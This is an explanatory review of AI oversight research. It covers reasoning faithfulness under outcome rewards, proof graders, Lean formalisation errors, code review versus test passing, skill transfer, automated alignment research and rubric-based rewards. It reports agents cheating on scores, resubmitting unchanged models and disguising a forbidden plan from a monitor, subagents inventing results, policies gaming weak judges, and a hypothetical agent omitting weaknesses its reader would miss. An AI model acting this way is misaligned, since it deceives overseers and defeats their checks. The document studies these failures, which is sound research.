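Wen and colleagues argue that rewarding correct answers also encourages sound reasoning. Their argument works only if a model's answer depends on the reasoning it writes. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) tested for this dependence in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, using 40 tasks from ReasoningGym, a collection of puzzles whose answers a program can score.

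They used two measures. The causal importance of reasoning (CIR) shows how much the written reasoning changes the answer. The researchers cut the reasoning off after its first *k* tokens, make the model answer at once, and record the probability *p<sub>k</sub>* that it gives to the answer it originally reached. They compare this with *p<sub>T</sub>*, the probability after all *T* tokens, and average over every cut-off point:

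$$\text{CIR} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T} \text{JS}(p_k, p_T)$$

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when the two probabilities are equal and grows as they move apart. Suppose *p<sub>T</sub>* is 0.9. If the probability was 0.9 from the first token on, CIR is 0 and the reasoning made no difference. If the probability stayed at 0.1 for the first half of the reasoning and then jumped to 0.9, CIR is about 0.18 (using natural logarithms).

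The other measure, sufficiency of reasoning (SR), shows whether the reasoning would lead another reader to a definite answer. The researchers delete the answer from the reasoning and have GPT-4o mini predict it twice, once with the question and once without. SR is the share of cases in which the two predictions match.

Yu and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, on final answers alone. Training improved its accuracy, but CIR fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and SR fell on 17. On a task about rearranging matrices, the model's answers got better while its reasoning shrank to a plan that named the operations without carrying them out. On a geometry task, both CIR and SR rose, and the model wrote out the equations of the lines and calculated where they met.

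This is probably because the model didn't need written reasoning for many of these puzzles. The researchers trained another copy to answer immediately. On tasks where both measures had ended below 0.15, this copy was about 5 percentage points more accurate on average than the one that reasoned. On the other tasks, it was about 18 points less accurate.

Yu and colleagues corrected the problem by adding SR or CIR to the reward for a correct answer. The reasoning improved on both measures, and accuracy stayed about the same. A model could raise its SR just by copying the question into its reasoning, so they also measured SR after removing any paraphrase of the question and found that it still improved. Showing the model a few dozen worked examples before reinforcement learning helped too.

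The natural remedy is therefore a better checker. A program can compute CIR, and SR needs only a narrow prediction from a second model. But neither measure tests whether the reasoning is correct. The faulty proof about p(x) could score well on both, because it leads a reader clearly to the answer 0. The models were small and most of the puzzles weren't mathematical, so the results don't contradict those of Wen and colleagues.

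In decomposed oversight, an overseer who checks every step of a model's stated reasoning learns little about how the model reached its answer if the answer doesn't depend on that reasoning.

### A judge for written proofs

Many mathematical problems ask for a proof and have no final answer to check. DeepSeek found that models trained on final answers still often wrote invalid proofs, and often accepted invalid proofs when asked to assess them. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company trained a language model to grade proofs and then used its grades as a reward. This was a considerable change from R1, where DeepSeek had given up learned step scores partly because it expected models to exploit them.

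The researchers collected 17,503 competition problems and had a model write proofs. Mathematicians scored a sample of these proofs as 1 for complete and rigorous, 0.5 for sound with minor errors or omissions, and 0 for fatally flawed. The grader learned to list the issues in a proof and then score it. Its reward was 1 minus the distance between its score and the mathematicians' score, if it followed the required format.

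This reward didn't check the grader's criticisms, so a grader could correctly give a bad proof 0 while citing errors that weren't there. DeepSeek therefore had mathematicians score the criticisms, and trained a second grader to judge whether the alleged errors exist and justify the score. The first grader's reward became the product of three numbers, which measured its format, the accuracy of its score, and the quality of its criticisms. On held-out proofs, the average quality of the criticisms rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the scores stayed equally accurate. The second grader supplied both these quality figures and the quality part of the training reward, so some of the improvement may reflect its biases.

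DeepSeek then trained a policy to write proofs and assess them as the grader would. In the reward, the grader's score for the proof has a weight of 0.76, and the honesty and quality of the self-assessment together have a weight of 0.24. The table below gives the highest reward available for several combinations.

| Grader's score for the proof | Score the policy gives itself | Highest possible reward |
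|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

A policy that fails to prove something does better by reporting the failure than by claiming success, and better still by repairing the proof before submitting it.

As the policy improved, its errors became harder to find, so the grader needed new training examples. To produce them, DeepSeek had the grader analyse each new proof many times. The second grader then voted on every analysis that reported a problem. If the vote upheld enough of the analyses that gave the lowest score, the proof received that score. If it upheld none of the reported problems, the proof received a 1. DeepSeek discarded the unclear cases or sent them to mathematicians. This procedure entirely replaced human scoring in the last two rounds of training, and Shao and colleagues report that its labels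 agreed well with experts' judgements.

The finished model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition where the best human score was 90. It used a lot of computation on each problem, starting with 64 proofs, analysing each one 64 times, and revising the best for up to 16 rounds or until one passed all 64 analyses. Mathematicians marked the final proofs, so these scores are stronger evidence than DeepSeek's comparisons with other companies' models on 91 easier problems, where DeepSeek's own grader marked the proofs.

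DeepSeek's system decomposes oversight only in a limited sense. It separates finding errors from confirming them, and confirming them is easier, as it was for the people who judged a model's criticisms in Saunders and colleagues' experiment. But the grader still reads the whole proof and gives it one score, and the 64 analyses are all attempts at the same question.

The second grader also reviews only the complaints that the first one makes, so it can remove false alarms but can't find an error that the first grader missed. Repeating the analysis helps if the misses are independent. If each analysis has a 10% chance of finding a certain flaw, the chance that 64 analyses all miss it is about 0.1%. But if the grader can't recognise that kind of flaw, 64 analyses do no better than one. The labelling procedure then marks the flawed proof as correct, and the next grader is trained on that label.

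For competition proofs, a single well-trained judge with a check on its criticisms seems to be enough. These proofs are short, and mathematicians can mark some of them to keep the grader accurate. Research proofs are harder to check. In February 2026 OpenAI released attempts at ten problems from First Proof, a set of research questions written by specialists. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) acknowledges that it is hard to establish whether such proofs are correct without expert review. According to Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim*, the company thought at least five attempts were probably correct, but experts had found an error in one that it had been confident about. An overseer has more reason to divide the checking by lemma when a proof is longer, though each judge may still need to know the field.

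### Formal statements that miss the intended problem

Lean, a proof assistant, can confirm that a proof establishes its formal statement, but not that the statement matches the intended problem. Suppose a translator formalises the claim about p(x) and declares x to be a natural number instead of a real one. Lean returns zero when a subtraction of natural numbers would go below zero, so no polynomial in natural numbers can be negative. The theorem then has a one-line proof that establishes nothing about p(x) for real x.

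*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) looked for such mistakes in five benchmarks for theorem-proving models, covering about 10,000 problems across 13 versions. Its programs flagged 4,833 possible defects and proved 398 of them mechanically, for instance by finding a counterexample to the theorem. Many problems appear in several versions and a flag isn't always a mistake, so neither number is an error rate. ProverBench, which has only 325 problems, accounts for 208 of the proven defects.

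One problem in CombiBench included the condition that no number smaller than N is a period of a certain pattern. The translator forgot to exclude 0, which is a period of everything under the formal definition. This made the condition impossible to meet, and since anything follows from an impossible condition, a model could prove the theorem without doing any combinatorics. Another formal statement included the inequality to be proved but left out the second half of the problem, which was to find when the two sides are equal.

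Some problems already contained errors before they were translated. One ProverBench problem gives the solutions of x² + y² − 1 = 4xy as x + u√3 = (2 + √3)ⁿ, where u = y − 2x, but the source had swapped x and u. The pair x = 1, y = 4 satisfies the equation, yet it makes the left side of the formula about 4.46, which isn't a power of 2 + √3.

Such defects can make a model look better or worse than it is. Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected 20 statements with proven defects. Two provers had solved none of the originals, which were impossible to prove, but solved three and two of the corrected versions. Scores fell when the researchers replaced weakened statements in the ProofNet benchmark with corrected ones. Harmonic's system Aristotle found a trivial proof of a problem by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The problem had been stated in a weaker form than he intended, and nobody had noticed until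 then. A policy trained on weakened statements like these would earn full reward for proving results that nobody wanted.

Better checkers can catch mechanical faults, such as impossible conditions, false theorems and subtractions that silently stop at zero, but they can't establish what the person who posed the problem meant. A decomposed overseer is a natural choice for checking that, because a judge can compare the parts of a formal statement with the original one at a time. The review prompt in *LeanReviewBench* (2026) has a model list the variables, conditions, quantifiers and conclusion of a Lean statement before comparing them with the mathematics. The audit prompt in *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) only instructs a model to review the formalisation for any errors.

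Ammanamanchi and colleagues tested a divided review, which asks about six kinds of error separately, on 92 problems with known labels. GPT-5.2 detected 91% of the errors, but only 24% of its alarms were correct. It did best on wrong definitions and missing requirements. It did worst on problems that were already wrong before translation, followed by mistranslations that take a deeper understanding of the mathematics to detect. These figures don't show whether six narrow questions work better than one broad one, but they suggest having models flag suspicious statements and a person decide. One expert can read all of a statement that is only a few lines long, so dividing the review matters mainly when there are thousands of statements or when a statement depends on many new definitions. *FormalProofBench* (2026) uses a simpler method, in which at least one person other than the contributor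 reviews each problem.

### Formal proofs that don't match the written ones

Even if the formal statement is right, the formal proof may differ from the written one. Bastounis and colleagues gave a chatbot running GPT-6 Astra the faulty proof about p(x) and asked it to write the argument in Lean. It returned a valid proof with the correct factors, so the Lean check confirmed the theorem but not the original argument.

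The same thing can happen in research. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can blow up in finite time. It published the proof both as a paper and in Lean. Bastounis and colleagues found that the two versions differ. One lemma in the paper bounds the first *m* derivatives of a function using *m* + 4 derivatives of the input. The closest result in the Lean code needs *m* + 5, so Lean checked a weaker claim than the one in the paper. Another estimate differs in both its bound and its method of proof.

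Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that OpenAI's written proof is wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution, and OpenAI says that its models may have produced two distinct proofs. The mismatch between the written proof and the Lean code matters to a mathematician who wants to use the lemma with four extra derivatives in other work, because Lean never checked that version, though it may not matter to someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true.

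Bastounis and colleagues also prove that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than the halting problem. That result covers all possible texts, so it doesn't show that any particular paper is hard to compare with its Lean code. The comparison divides well into separate checks of each lemma. When the researchers pointed GPT-6 Astra to the single lemma and asked about discrepancies, it found the extra derivative in less than four minutes. They had told it where to look, but an overseer could ask the same question about every lemma without first deciding which ones are suspicious.

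The proof supplement to *Quantitative global regularity for Navier–Stokes equations with odd viscosity* (2026) states that Lean has verified the theorem but not the written proof, because the formal proof follows the written one at some steps and departs from it at others.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

In August 2026 OpenAI released ten mathematical results by an AI system. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* says that the company helped to formalise the proofs in Lean and takes responsibility for their correctness. On 6 October it published 722 manuscripts, in 372 families of related results, from an evaluation in which an unreleased model attempted about 4,000 problems. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results have a formalisation, so most rest on written proofs alone.

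The first errors became known within a day. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others. According to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026), the error invalidated the central argument of one manuscript and a construction that the other two had borrowed from it. This is a small example of the correlated errors that worry Bowkis and colleagues. A judge who read only one of the two dependent manuscripts and assumed the construction was correct could have approved every remaining step.

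Reviewing the rest will take a long time. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in his area and considered seven relevant, only one of which had been verified in Lean. By late November, the formalised share was still about 42%, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expected most of the results to be correct or fixable but thought some of the unformalised proofs would contain errors, possibly serious ones.

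The best way to resolve doubts about whether these theorems are true is to formalise more of the work, starting with the constructions that several manuscripts share. Until that is done, a decomposed overseer could help by tracing which results depend on which and sending the shared lemmas to specialists first. Neither approach settles whether a result is new, important or comprehensible, and one mathematician couldn't understand the manuscript on one of his favourite problems. Those judgements need an expert in the subject, and it isn't obvious that splitting them up would make them easier.

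### Code that passes its tests but isn't ready to merge

Software projects judge a change by whether their maintainers will merge it, as well as by whether it passes tests. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, compared the two standards on SWE-bench Verified, the set of repairs to real software. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) reports that four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 patches by five models, 265 of which had passed the benchmark's tests. The patches covered 95 of the benchmark's 500 issues, and the maintainers weren't told whether a person or a model had written each one.

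Maintainers don't always agree with each other or with earlier decisions. METR therefore included 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged, and the maintainers accepted 68% of them. METR divided each model's acceptance rate by this figure, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted would score 50%. After this adjustment, roughly half of the patches that passed the tests weren't good enough to merge. Averaged over the five models, the share of issues resolved was 24 percentage points lower by the maintainers' standard than by the tests.

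The maintainers rejected patches mainly because the patches didn't fix the reported problem, broke other code, or worked but were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. The mix of reasons changed between models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than its predecessor, but maintainers also found more passing patches that didn't do what they should. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude Opus 4 mostly in code quality.

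An earlier METR comparison, from 2025, covered one model on 18 tasks, with METR's own staff as reviewers. Human solutions to those tasks changed over 500 lines on average, compared with about 17 in the newer sample. Because of these differences, we can't tell from the two studies whether the gap has narrowed. In the newer study, METR found weak signs that merge rates were improving more slowly than test scores, but these disappeared when it counted only the models that were the best at their release.

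METR doesn't claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable patches. The models had one attempt each, while a human developer usually gets comments and tries again. Better instructions might have prevented many of the style problems. The newest model dates from 2025, and the reviewers worked without the automated checks they normally have.

He and colleagues reported in July 2026 that the rates at which changes were merged and later reverted (undone) stayed flat while output doubled. This is reassuring, because if much of the added code were bad despite passing its tests, reviewers should have rejected or reverted a larger share of changes. The finding is also compatible with METR's result if developers correct a model's first attempt before they submit it. But both rates depend on what reviewers notice, and a reviewer with twice as much to read may become less strict. Code that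 works but is hard to maintain may also stay in a project for years without anyone reverting it.

The best remedy depends on why a patch falls short. If it doesn't fix the problem or breaks something else, the obvious remedy is better tests, which developers can reuse in training. A program can also enforce formatting rules. Deciding whether a patch is needlessly complicated or fits the project's design takes judgement, which a single maintainer can supply for a 17-line change. For a 500-line change, dividing the review makes more sense, with separate questions about duplicated code, unrelated edits and each part of the design. Someone who knows the project still has to decide whether the parts belong together.

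## Whether skill learned on checkable tasks carries over to the rest

No test suite measures whether a patch fits a project's design, but a model that learned to program by passing tests may also have learned some sense of good design. If skill carries over like this often enough, developers could train models on checkable tasks and get competent work on other tasks without building a special overseer for those.

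Dario Amodei argued that skill can carry over in a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. He compared reinforcement learning with the early history of language models. GPT-1 learned from a narrow collection of text, mostly fiction as he remembers it, and getting better at predicting that text didn't help much with other kinds. GPT-2 learned from a broad sample of the internet and began to do things nobody had taught it, such as continuing the pattern in a list of house sizes and prices, which amounts to a rough linear regression. Amodei thinks reinforcement learning is going through the same change. Developers started with competition mathematics, added code, and are now adding many other tasks, in the hope that enough variety will lead the model to generalise.

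Patel objected that Amodei's emphasis on verification suggested a lack of faith in generalisation, since people get good at things whether or not anyone can verify the result. Amodei answered, "We already see substantial generalization from things that verify to things that don't." He put the chance of a "country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years at 90%. Apart from events such as a war over Taiwan, his remaining doubt was about tasks that are hard to verify, such as planning a mission to Mars, making a discovery like CRISPR or writing a novel. If he is wrong, he expects models to do everything verifiable and many but not all other tasks.

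His answer didn't say which tasks had improved or how anyone had measured the improvement. The comparison with GPT-2 also has a weakness here. As Amodei says, researchers could measure how well the early models predicted many kinds of text, so they could see when a model began to generalise, but they have no such measure for a plan for a mission to Mars.

### Why good writing is weak evidence

Current models write well, even though no program can check whether a story is good. Bowkis and colleagues, who cite the interview, think this has a simpler explanation than skill carrying over from checkable tasks. People judge writing reliably, so developers can train models on it directly, using human feedback or the model's own critiques. If so, success at writing is little evidence of how well models will do on tasks where human feedback is unreliable. Amodei also describes reinforcement learning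 as including subjective rewards of this kind, alongside the objective ones for mathematics and code.

DeepSeek's results fit this explanation. R1-Zero scored almost as well as R1 on competition mathematics but far worse on open-ended requests, and only R1 had learned from written examples and preference-based rewards. Training on checkable tasks may still have raised R1-Zero's score on open-ended requests. Testing this would require the same model's score on those requests before that training.

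A good test of Amodei's claim would therefore use a fuzzy task that the model has had no direct feedback on, but that someone can still judge well.

### Being able to do a task and trying to do it

Even a convincing result on such a test would not settle whether a model will do good work that nobody can check. The model needs both the ability to do the work and the disposition to do its best when nobody could tell the difference, and one could carry over from checkable tasks without the other.

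Suppose an agent examines the evidence that a new model is safe and can find ten weaknesses in that evidence. The person who reads its report would notice if seven of them were left out, but wouldn't notice if the other three were. An agent that does its best reports all ten. An equally able agent that has learned to do whatever its reader rewards reports only the seven, and the reader gives both agents full marks.

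The two agents' records on checkable tasks would also look the same. When a checker detects every mistake that matters, doing one's best and doing what the checker rewards lead to the same behaviour and the same reward. A high score shows that the model has the ability, but not which disposition produced the score. Greater ability may even widen the difference between the two agents, because working out what a reader will overlook is also a skill. The second agent need not have a hidden objective, since it may simply have learned from reviewers who never rewarded it for the last three weaknesses.

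Poor work on a fuzzy task also doesn't prove a lack of ability, since it may come from a lack of effort.

Researchers could test a model's disposition with tasks whose answers they know, but which the model has reason to think nobody can check. This works only while the model doesn't recognise the test. In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike reports early signs that Anthropic's models could tell when they were being evaluated. The company removed a dataset that had made Claude Opus 4.5 much more likely to recognise evaluations. Leike's best guess is that this awareness has only a minor effect on measured alignment, though he says he can't speak for other companies' models.

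### Transfer between subjects with known answers

There is better evidence on ability, at least for transfer between subjects that all have checkable answers. Rahman and colleagues used GRPO to train small models on mathematics, science or puzzles about graphs, then tested them on the other subjects. In one set of experiments, each model trained repeatedly on only eight problems. The table gives the improvement, in percentage points, by the time the training reward came within 1% of its peak. SCP-Hard is a set of difficult science questions.

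| Model | Trained on | Gain on MATH-500 | Gain on SCP-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Mathematics | 32.1 | 7.0 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Science | 32.3 | 6.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Mathematics | 29.7 | 10.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Science | 25.3 | 14.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Mathematics | 10.8 | 3.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Science | 7.3 | 1.8 |

Every model improved in the subject it hadn't practised. Rahman and colleagues found more transfer in models whose training reward rose slowly. The Llama model reached its peak reward within about 60 steps, compared with 160 to 300 for the Qwen models, and its gains in other subjects were small. Many of its correct answers came after reasoning that didn't support them, another sign that it was memorising the problems. Its answers were also more varied than those of the Qwen models, so a lack of exploration doesn't explain its small gains.

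However, the table also gives a reason to doubt that the models learned a new skill and carried it over. Qwen2.5-1.5B gained almost exactly as much on mathematics from eight science problems as from eight mathematics problems, which is easier to explain if the training drew out mathematics that the model had already learned from its earlier training text. Training on graph puzzles raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score by 21.0 points, but in the work that Gupta and Joshi surveyed, random rewards raised the same model's score by 21.4. The experiments differ in their details, so the match may be partly a coincidence, but a gain of this size on this benchmark isn't good evidence of transfer.

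Other models sometimes show no transfer. When Cai and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B on mathematics with correct rewards, its science score did not change.

If training on checkable tasks mostly draws out what a model already knows, the skill should carry over better to hard-to-check tasks when the earlier training text contained more good work of that kind. It should therefore carry over better to writing fiction than to assessing whether a highly capable model is safe, because there is plenty of good fiction to learn from but very few sound safety assessments of such models.

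### Two research questions without an answer key

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, came closer to a proper test of Amodei's claim. They took the central questions from two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but weren't yet public, so the agent couldn't look up the findings. The agent, running Claude Opus 4.8, worked on each question for six days, with $3,000 to spend on model use and further credits for GPUs. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed its work as they would a conference submission. They were well placed to judge it because they had spent months on the same question.

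One question was how language models' personas are structured and how far people can control them. The other was how to build a detector that warns when a tabular model's input data no longer resemble the data the model was designed for.

The agents completed all the engineering. They ran hundreds of experiments, repaired crashing GPU machines and produced complete papers, and they needed human help with only one technical fault, a bug in the software that ran them. Nine of the eleven collaborators who answered a question about this beforehand expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve. But the reviewers gave the papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

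The reviewers considered the agents' opening ideas reasonable and similar to their own early approaches, but the agents handled setbacks badly. The agent studying personas planned to explore for 42 hours but settled on a method after five. The agent building the detector tried and abandoned six approaches within 14 hours, then wrote a paper arguing that no detector of this kind could work. Viet Nguyen, one of the original authors, called that conclusion "a huge leap" from a few failed attempts.

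The agents could send drafts to an AI reviewer that saw only the finished paper, and it found many of the flaws that the human experts later found. For example, both the AI reviewer and the expert objected that the agent had hand-picked the personality traits it studied. The AI reviewer never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds, but the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of redesigning the experiments.

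Kirgis and colleagues suggest that an AI reviewer this critical might supply a reward for training better researchers. They add that both papers were bad, so the experiment can't show whether the reviewer would recognise a good one or reject everything.

The experiment didn't compare the same model before and after training on checkable tasks, so it isn't a controlled study of transfer. Still, the result is what one would expect if engineering skill had improved much faster than judgement. The experiment also gives Amodei's view some support. The same model produced much worse writing and literature reviews in trial runs without extended reasoning, so reasoning does seem to help with some fuzzy parts of research. But the deeper problems were the same with and without it.

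The agents' honesty was encouraging. Kirgis and colleagues read the logs and code and found no significant reward hacking. The agents dropped attractive initial claims when the evidence contradicted them. Subagents invented or misreported a result five times, and the main agent, which had instructions to double-check, caught it each time.

Their effort is harder to interpret. Both agents left more than half of their model budget unspent, and one declared its paper finished seven hours before the deadline, just after another rejection. Laziness could explain this, or a poor sense of what an agent can do in seven hours. Kirgis and colleagues favour the second explanation, and a later run supports them. When they gave the detector question to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it spent its whole $3,000 in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left, which looks more like bad planning than a lack of effort.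 It also made most of the same research mistakes.

Two questions are a small sample. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach. Some of the core team have publicly doubted that runaway self-improvement is imminent, and they acknowledge that this could have affected the design and the interpretation. The team plans to repeat the evaluation with more papers and newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5.

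### Turning a fuzzy problem into a score

Developers may not need carry-over if they can give a fuzzy problem a score and let agents raise it. Anthropic tried this in April 2026 on weak-to-strong supervision, in which a strong model learns only from a weaker model's judgements. The weak model stands in for people who will have to supervise systems more capable than themselves. The agents' target was the performance gap recovered (PGR):

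$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student's score} - \text{weak teacher's score}}{\text{student's best possible score} - \text{weak teacher's score}}$$

Suppose the weak teacher scores 60% and the student could reach 80% with correct labels. A student that reaches 70% has a PGR of 0.5.

According to Anthropic, two of its researchers spent seven days on four promising methods and reached a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 0.23. Automated researchers then worked for five more days, a total of 800 hours between them, and reached 0.97 at a cost of about $18,000. The Decoder describes them as nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 with a shared forum and a server that scored their attempts. Jiaxin Wen, Qiu and colleagues conclude in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that automating such research is already practical. But The Decoder reported that the gains vanished in production.

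One objection to this work is that researchers can calculate PGR only when they have the correct answers, which they need both to score the student and to find out how well it could do. They have those answers because people can already judge the tasks. The harder problem is tasks where nobody has the answers, and a method that does well when answers are available may fail there. Leike counts PGR among the field's successes in making progress measurable, but he makes a similar point about future models. When people can no longer understand what a model does, he expects the work to feel like improving a score on a test that they can't look at and don't fully trust.

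Anthropic's next attempt, in August, used failures that are easier to observe. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, teams of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents tried to train small models to avoid one failure at a time, such as sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief) or giving in to jailbreaks. Each trial could use about 30 minutes of training on one GPU. The score on each of three to five benchmarks was the fraction of the gap between the original model's result and a perfect score that the new model had closed. The agents' overall score was the geometric mean of these fractions, which stopped them from neglecting any benchmark. If a method closed half the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third, its overall score was 0, although the ordinary average would be 0.33.

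The researchers guarded against several ways of gaming the score. The agents never saw the test questions, a monitor read their code before each trial, and a method failed if it clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions. For all ten failures, the highest-scoring method also improved results on a benchmark the agents didn't know about. The selected methods kept their benefit on models up to 4.7 times larger and mostly did well in Petri, an automated audit designed to provoke bad behaviour over several turns of conversation.

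The agents' best method also beat the best human one on all seven failures the human participants covered. Those participants were 28 safety researchers, who each had up to eight hours to propose a method but couldn't test and revise their ideas. Because of this, and because the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 noisy results, the researchers who ran the study don't treat this as a direct comparison.

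The agents in Anthropic's study and in the main runs by Kirgis and colleagues used the same model, Claude Opus 4.8, but got very different results. In Anthropic's study, people had already decided what counted as progress, and an agent could find out within an hour whether an idea had worked. The agents didn't need to judge which directions were promising if they could try 150 of them.

Scoring the problem still required fuzzy judgement, because somebody had to choose the benchmarks. The choice mattered because improving the score on one benchmark didn't lead to general improvement. The agents also had nothing to work on when a failure had no benchmark, and failures that first appear in more capable models are likely to have none.

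Some agents cheated by trying to raise the score without improving the method. The researchers found this in 39 of 1,601 trials (2.4%). In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged model hoping for a luckier score, which one agent described as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". In others, agents copied a benchmark's format into their training data or disguised a forbidden plan from the monitor. None of these attempts produced a method that the researchers reported. The researchers detected the cheating partly by reading the agents' reasoning, and they say these agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection. The 2.4% therefore covers only detected cheating by agents that were fairly open about it, and doesn't show how agents behave when nobody could find out.

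In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 prepared training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a somewhat more capable model. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best model trained on its data scored 65% on the Petri audit, using only about 2,400 examples, compared with 72% for the released model. However, Sonnet 5 was optimising for the Petri score, so the audit was no longer an independent test.

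### Confirming that a skill has carried over

Bowkis and colleagues give an example of the general difficulty. Suppose developers want an agent to design experiments that reveal whether a model is honest, but they can't score such designs reliably. Instead, they train the agent to predict the results of existing honesty tests, because a program can score those predictions. The tasks are similar, and an agent that predicts the results well may have learned a lot about what makes models behave as they do. But if the existing tests measure honesty poorly, the agent has learned to predict the results of poor tests. Checking whether it designs good experiments still requires someone who can recognise one.

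This is why Kirgis and colleagues needed the original authors. A reader who lacked the authors' knowledge would have seen a complete paper with working code and careful caveats, and might have concluded that research skill had carried over.

A good enough theory of how models generalise would let developers predict whether skill carries over to a task without judging the results. Bowkis and colleagues recommend working on such a theory, though researchers would still have to test it on tasks whose results they can judge. They also propose testing oversight methods on completed research projects that a model hasn't seen, and using the same projects to compare how well different training tasks prepare a model for research. Because people completed these projects, success on them may not extend to problems that people can't solve or check.

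The remaining option is to get better at judging the real task, and decomposed oversight is one candidate for doing so. Bowkis and colleagues point out that developers could then train on the easier task and use the overseer only to confirm that the skill had carried over. This check would need far fewer verdicts than training on the overseer's judgements. If an agent fails on 5% of its tasks, a random sample of 60 has about a 95% chance of including at least one failure. At ten hours per verdict, judging the sample would take 600 hours, which is feasible before an important release, but scoring millions of answers at that rate would be far too slow.

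That calculation assumes that the overseer recognises every failure it sees. If it recognises only half of them, the chance of finding one drops to about 78%, and if it can't recognise any of them, a larger sample won't help. The calculation also assumes that the agent does the sampled tasks in the same way as the others. An agent that tries harder when it expects a careful review could pass, and the developers would know that it can do the tasks well but not whether it does so when it doesn't expect such a review.

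## Whether rubrics hold up as training rewards

An overseer that supplies the training reward has to withstand training against its own verdicts, unlike one that only checks a sample of finished work. Developers already use rubrics, a form of decomposed judgement, to supply rewards. A rubric lists what a good answer to a particular prompt should and shouldn't contain, and a judge, usually a language model, marks each item as met or unmet. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, call rubric rewards a standard way to train models on tasks without verifiable answers. Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, include decomposability in their definition of a rubric, so its criteria should be separate units that a judge can check independently.

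### Scoring an answer by its criteria

Each criterion *k* has a weight *w<sub>k</sub>*, which is positive for something the answer should contain and negative for something it should avoid. The judge sets *g<sub>k</sub>* to 1 if the criterion describes the answer and to 0 otherwise. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, define the reward as the weighted share of criteria on which the answer does what it should:

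$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k\, g_k + \sum_{w_k<0} |w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

Suppose the woman with low iron stores asks a model whether she should take supplements, and the rubric has four criteria.

| Criterion | Weight | True of the answer? | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says that iron may reduce fatigue even without anaemia | 5 | Yes | 5 |
| Advises finding the cause of the low iron and repeating the blood test | 4 | No | 0 |
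| Mentions common side effects, such as constipation | 2 | Yes | 2 |
| Cites a trial that doesn't exist | −4 | No | 4 |

The answer recommends another blood test but doesn't mention looking for a cause, so it fails the second criterion, which requires both. It earns 11 out of 15 points, a reward of 0.73. A judge that overlooks the omission would give it 1.00.

Under GRPO, one such mistake can reverse the direction of the update. If the other three answers in the group score 1.00, 0.87 and 0.87, an answer that scores 0.73 is below the average of 0.87, and training makes it less likely. If the same answer scores 1.00 instead, it is above the new average of 0.93, and training makes it more likely. Fan and Yoon (2026) point out in *MetaRubric* that correcting a single wrong award can change the sign of an answer's advantage.

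Suppose the answer also claims that drinking tea helps the body absorb iron, when tea does the opposite. The rubric has no criterion about tea, so even a perfect judge would leave the score unchanged. A better judge can correct scoring errors only on the criteria the rubric includes.

### Training against a weak and a strong judge

Mahmoud and colleagues studied both problems. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 12,500 medical prompts and, separately, on about 19,800 science prompts. In each domain, they trained one policy with rewards from a cheap, weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) and another with rewards from a stronger one (GPT-OSS-120B). A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 graded the same answers against the same rubrics, but its verdicts did not affect training.

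Every 25 steps, the researchers took the criteria that the training judge had newly credited since the previous check and calculated what share of them, by weight, all three panel models rejected.

| Training judge | Domain | Agreement with the panel on the original model's answers | New credits that the panel rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | 82.9% | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | 75.8% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
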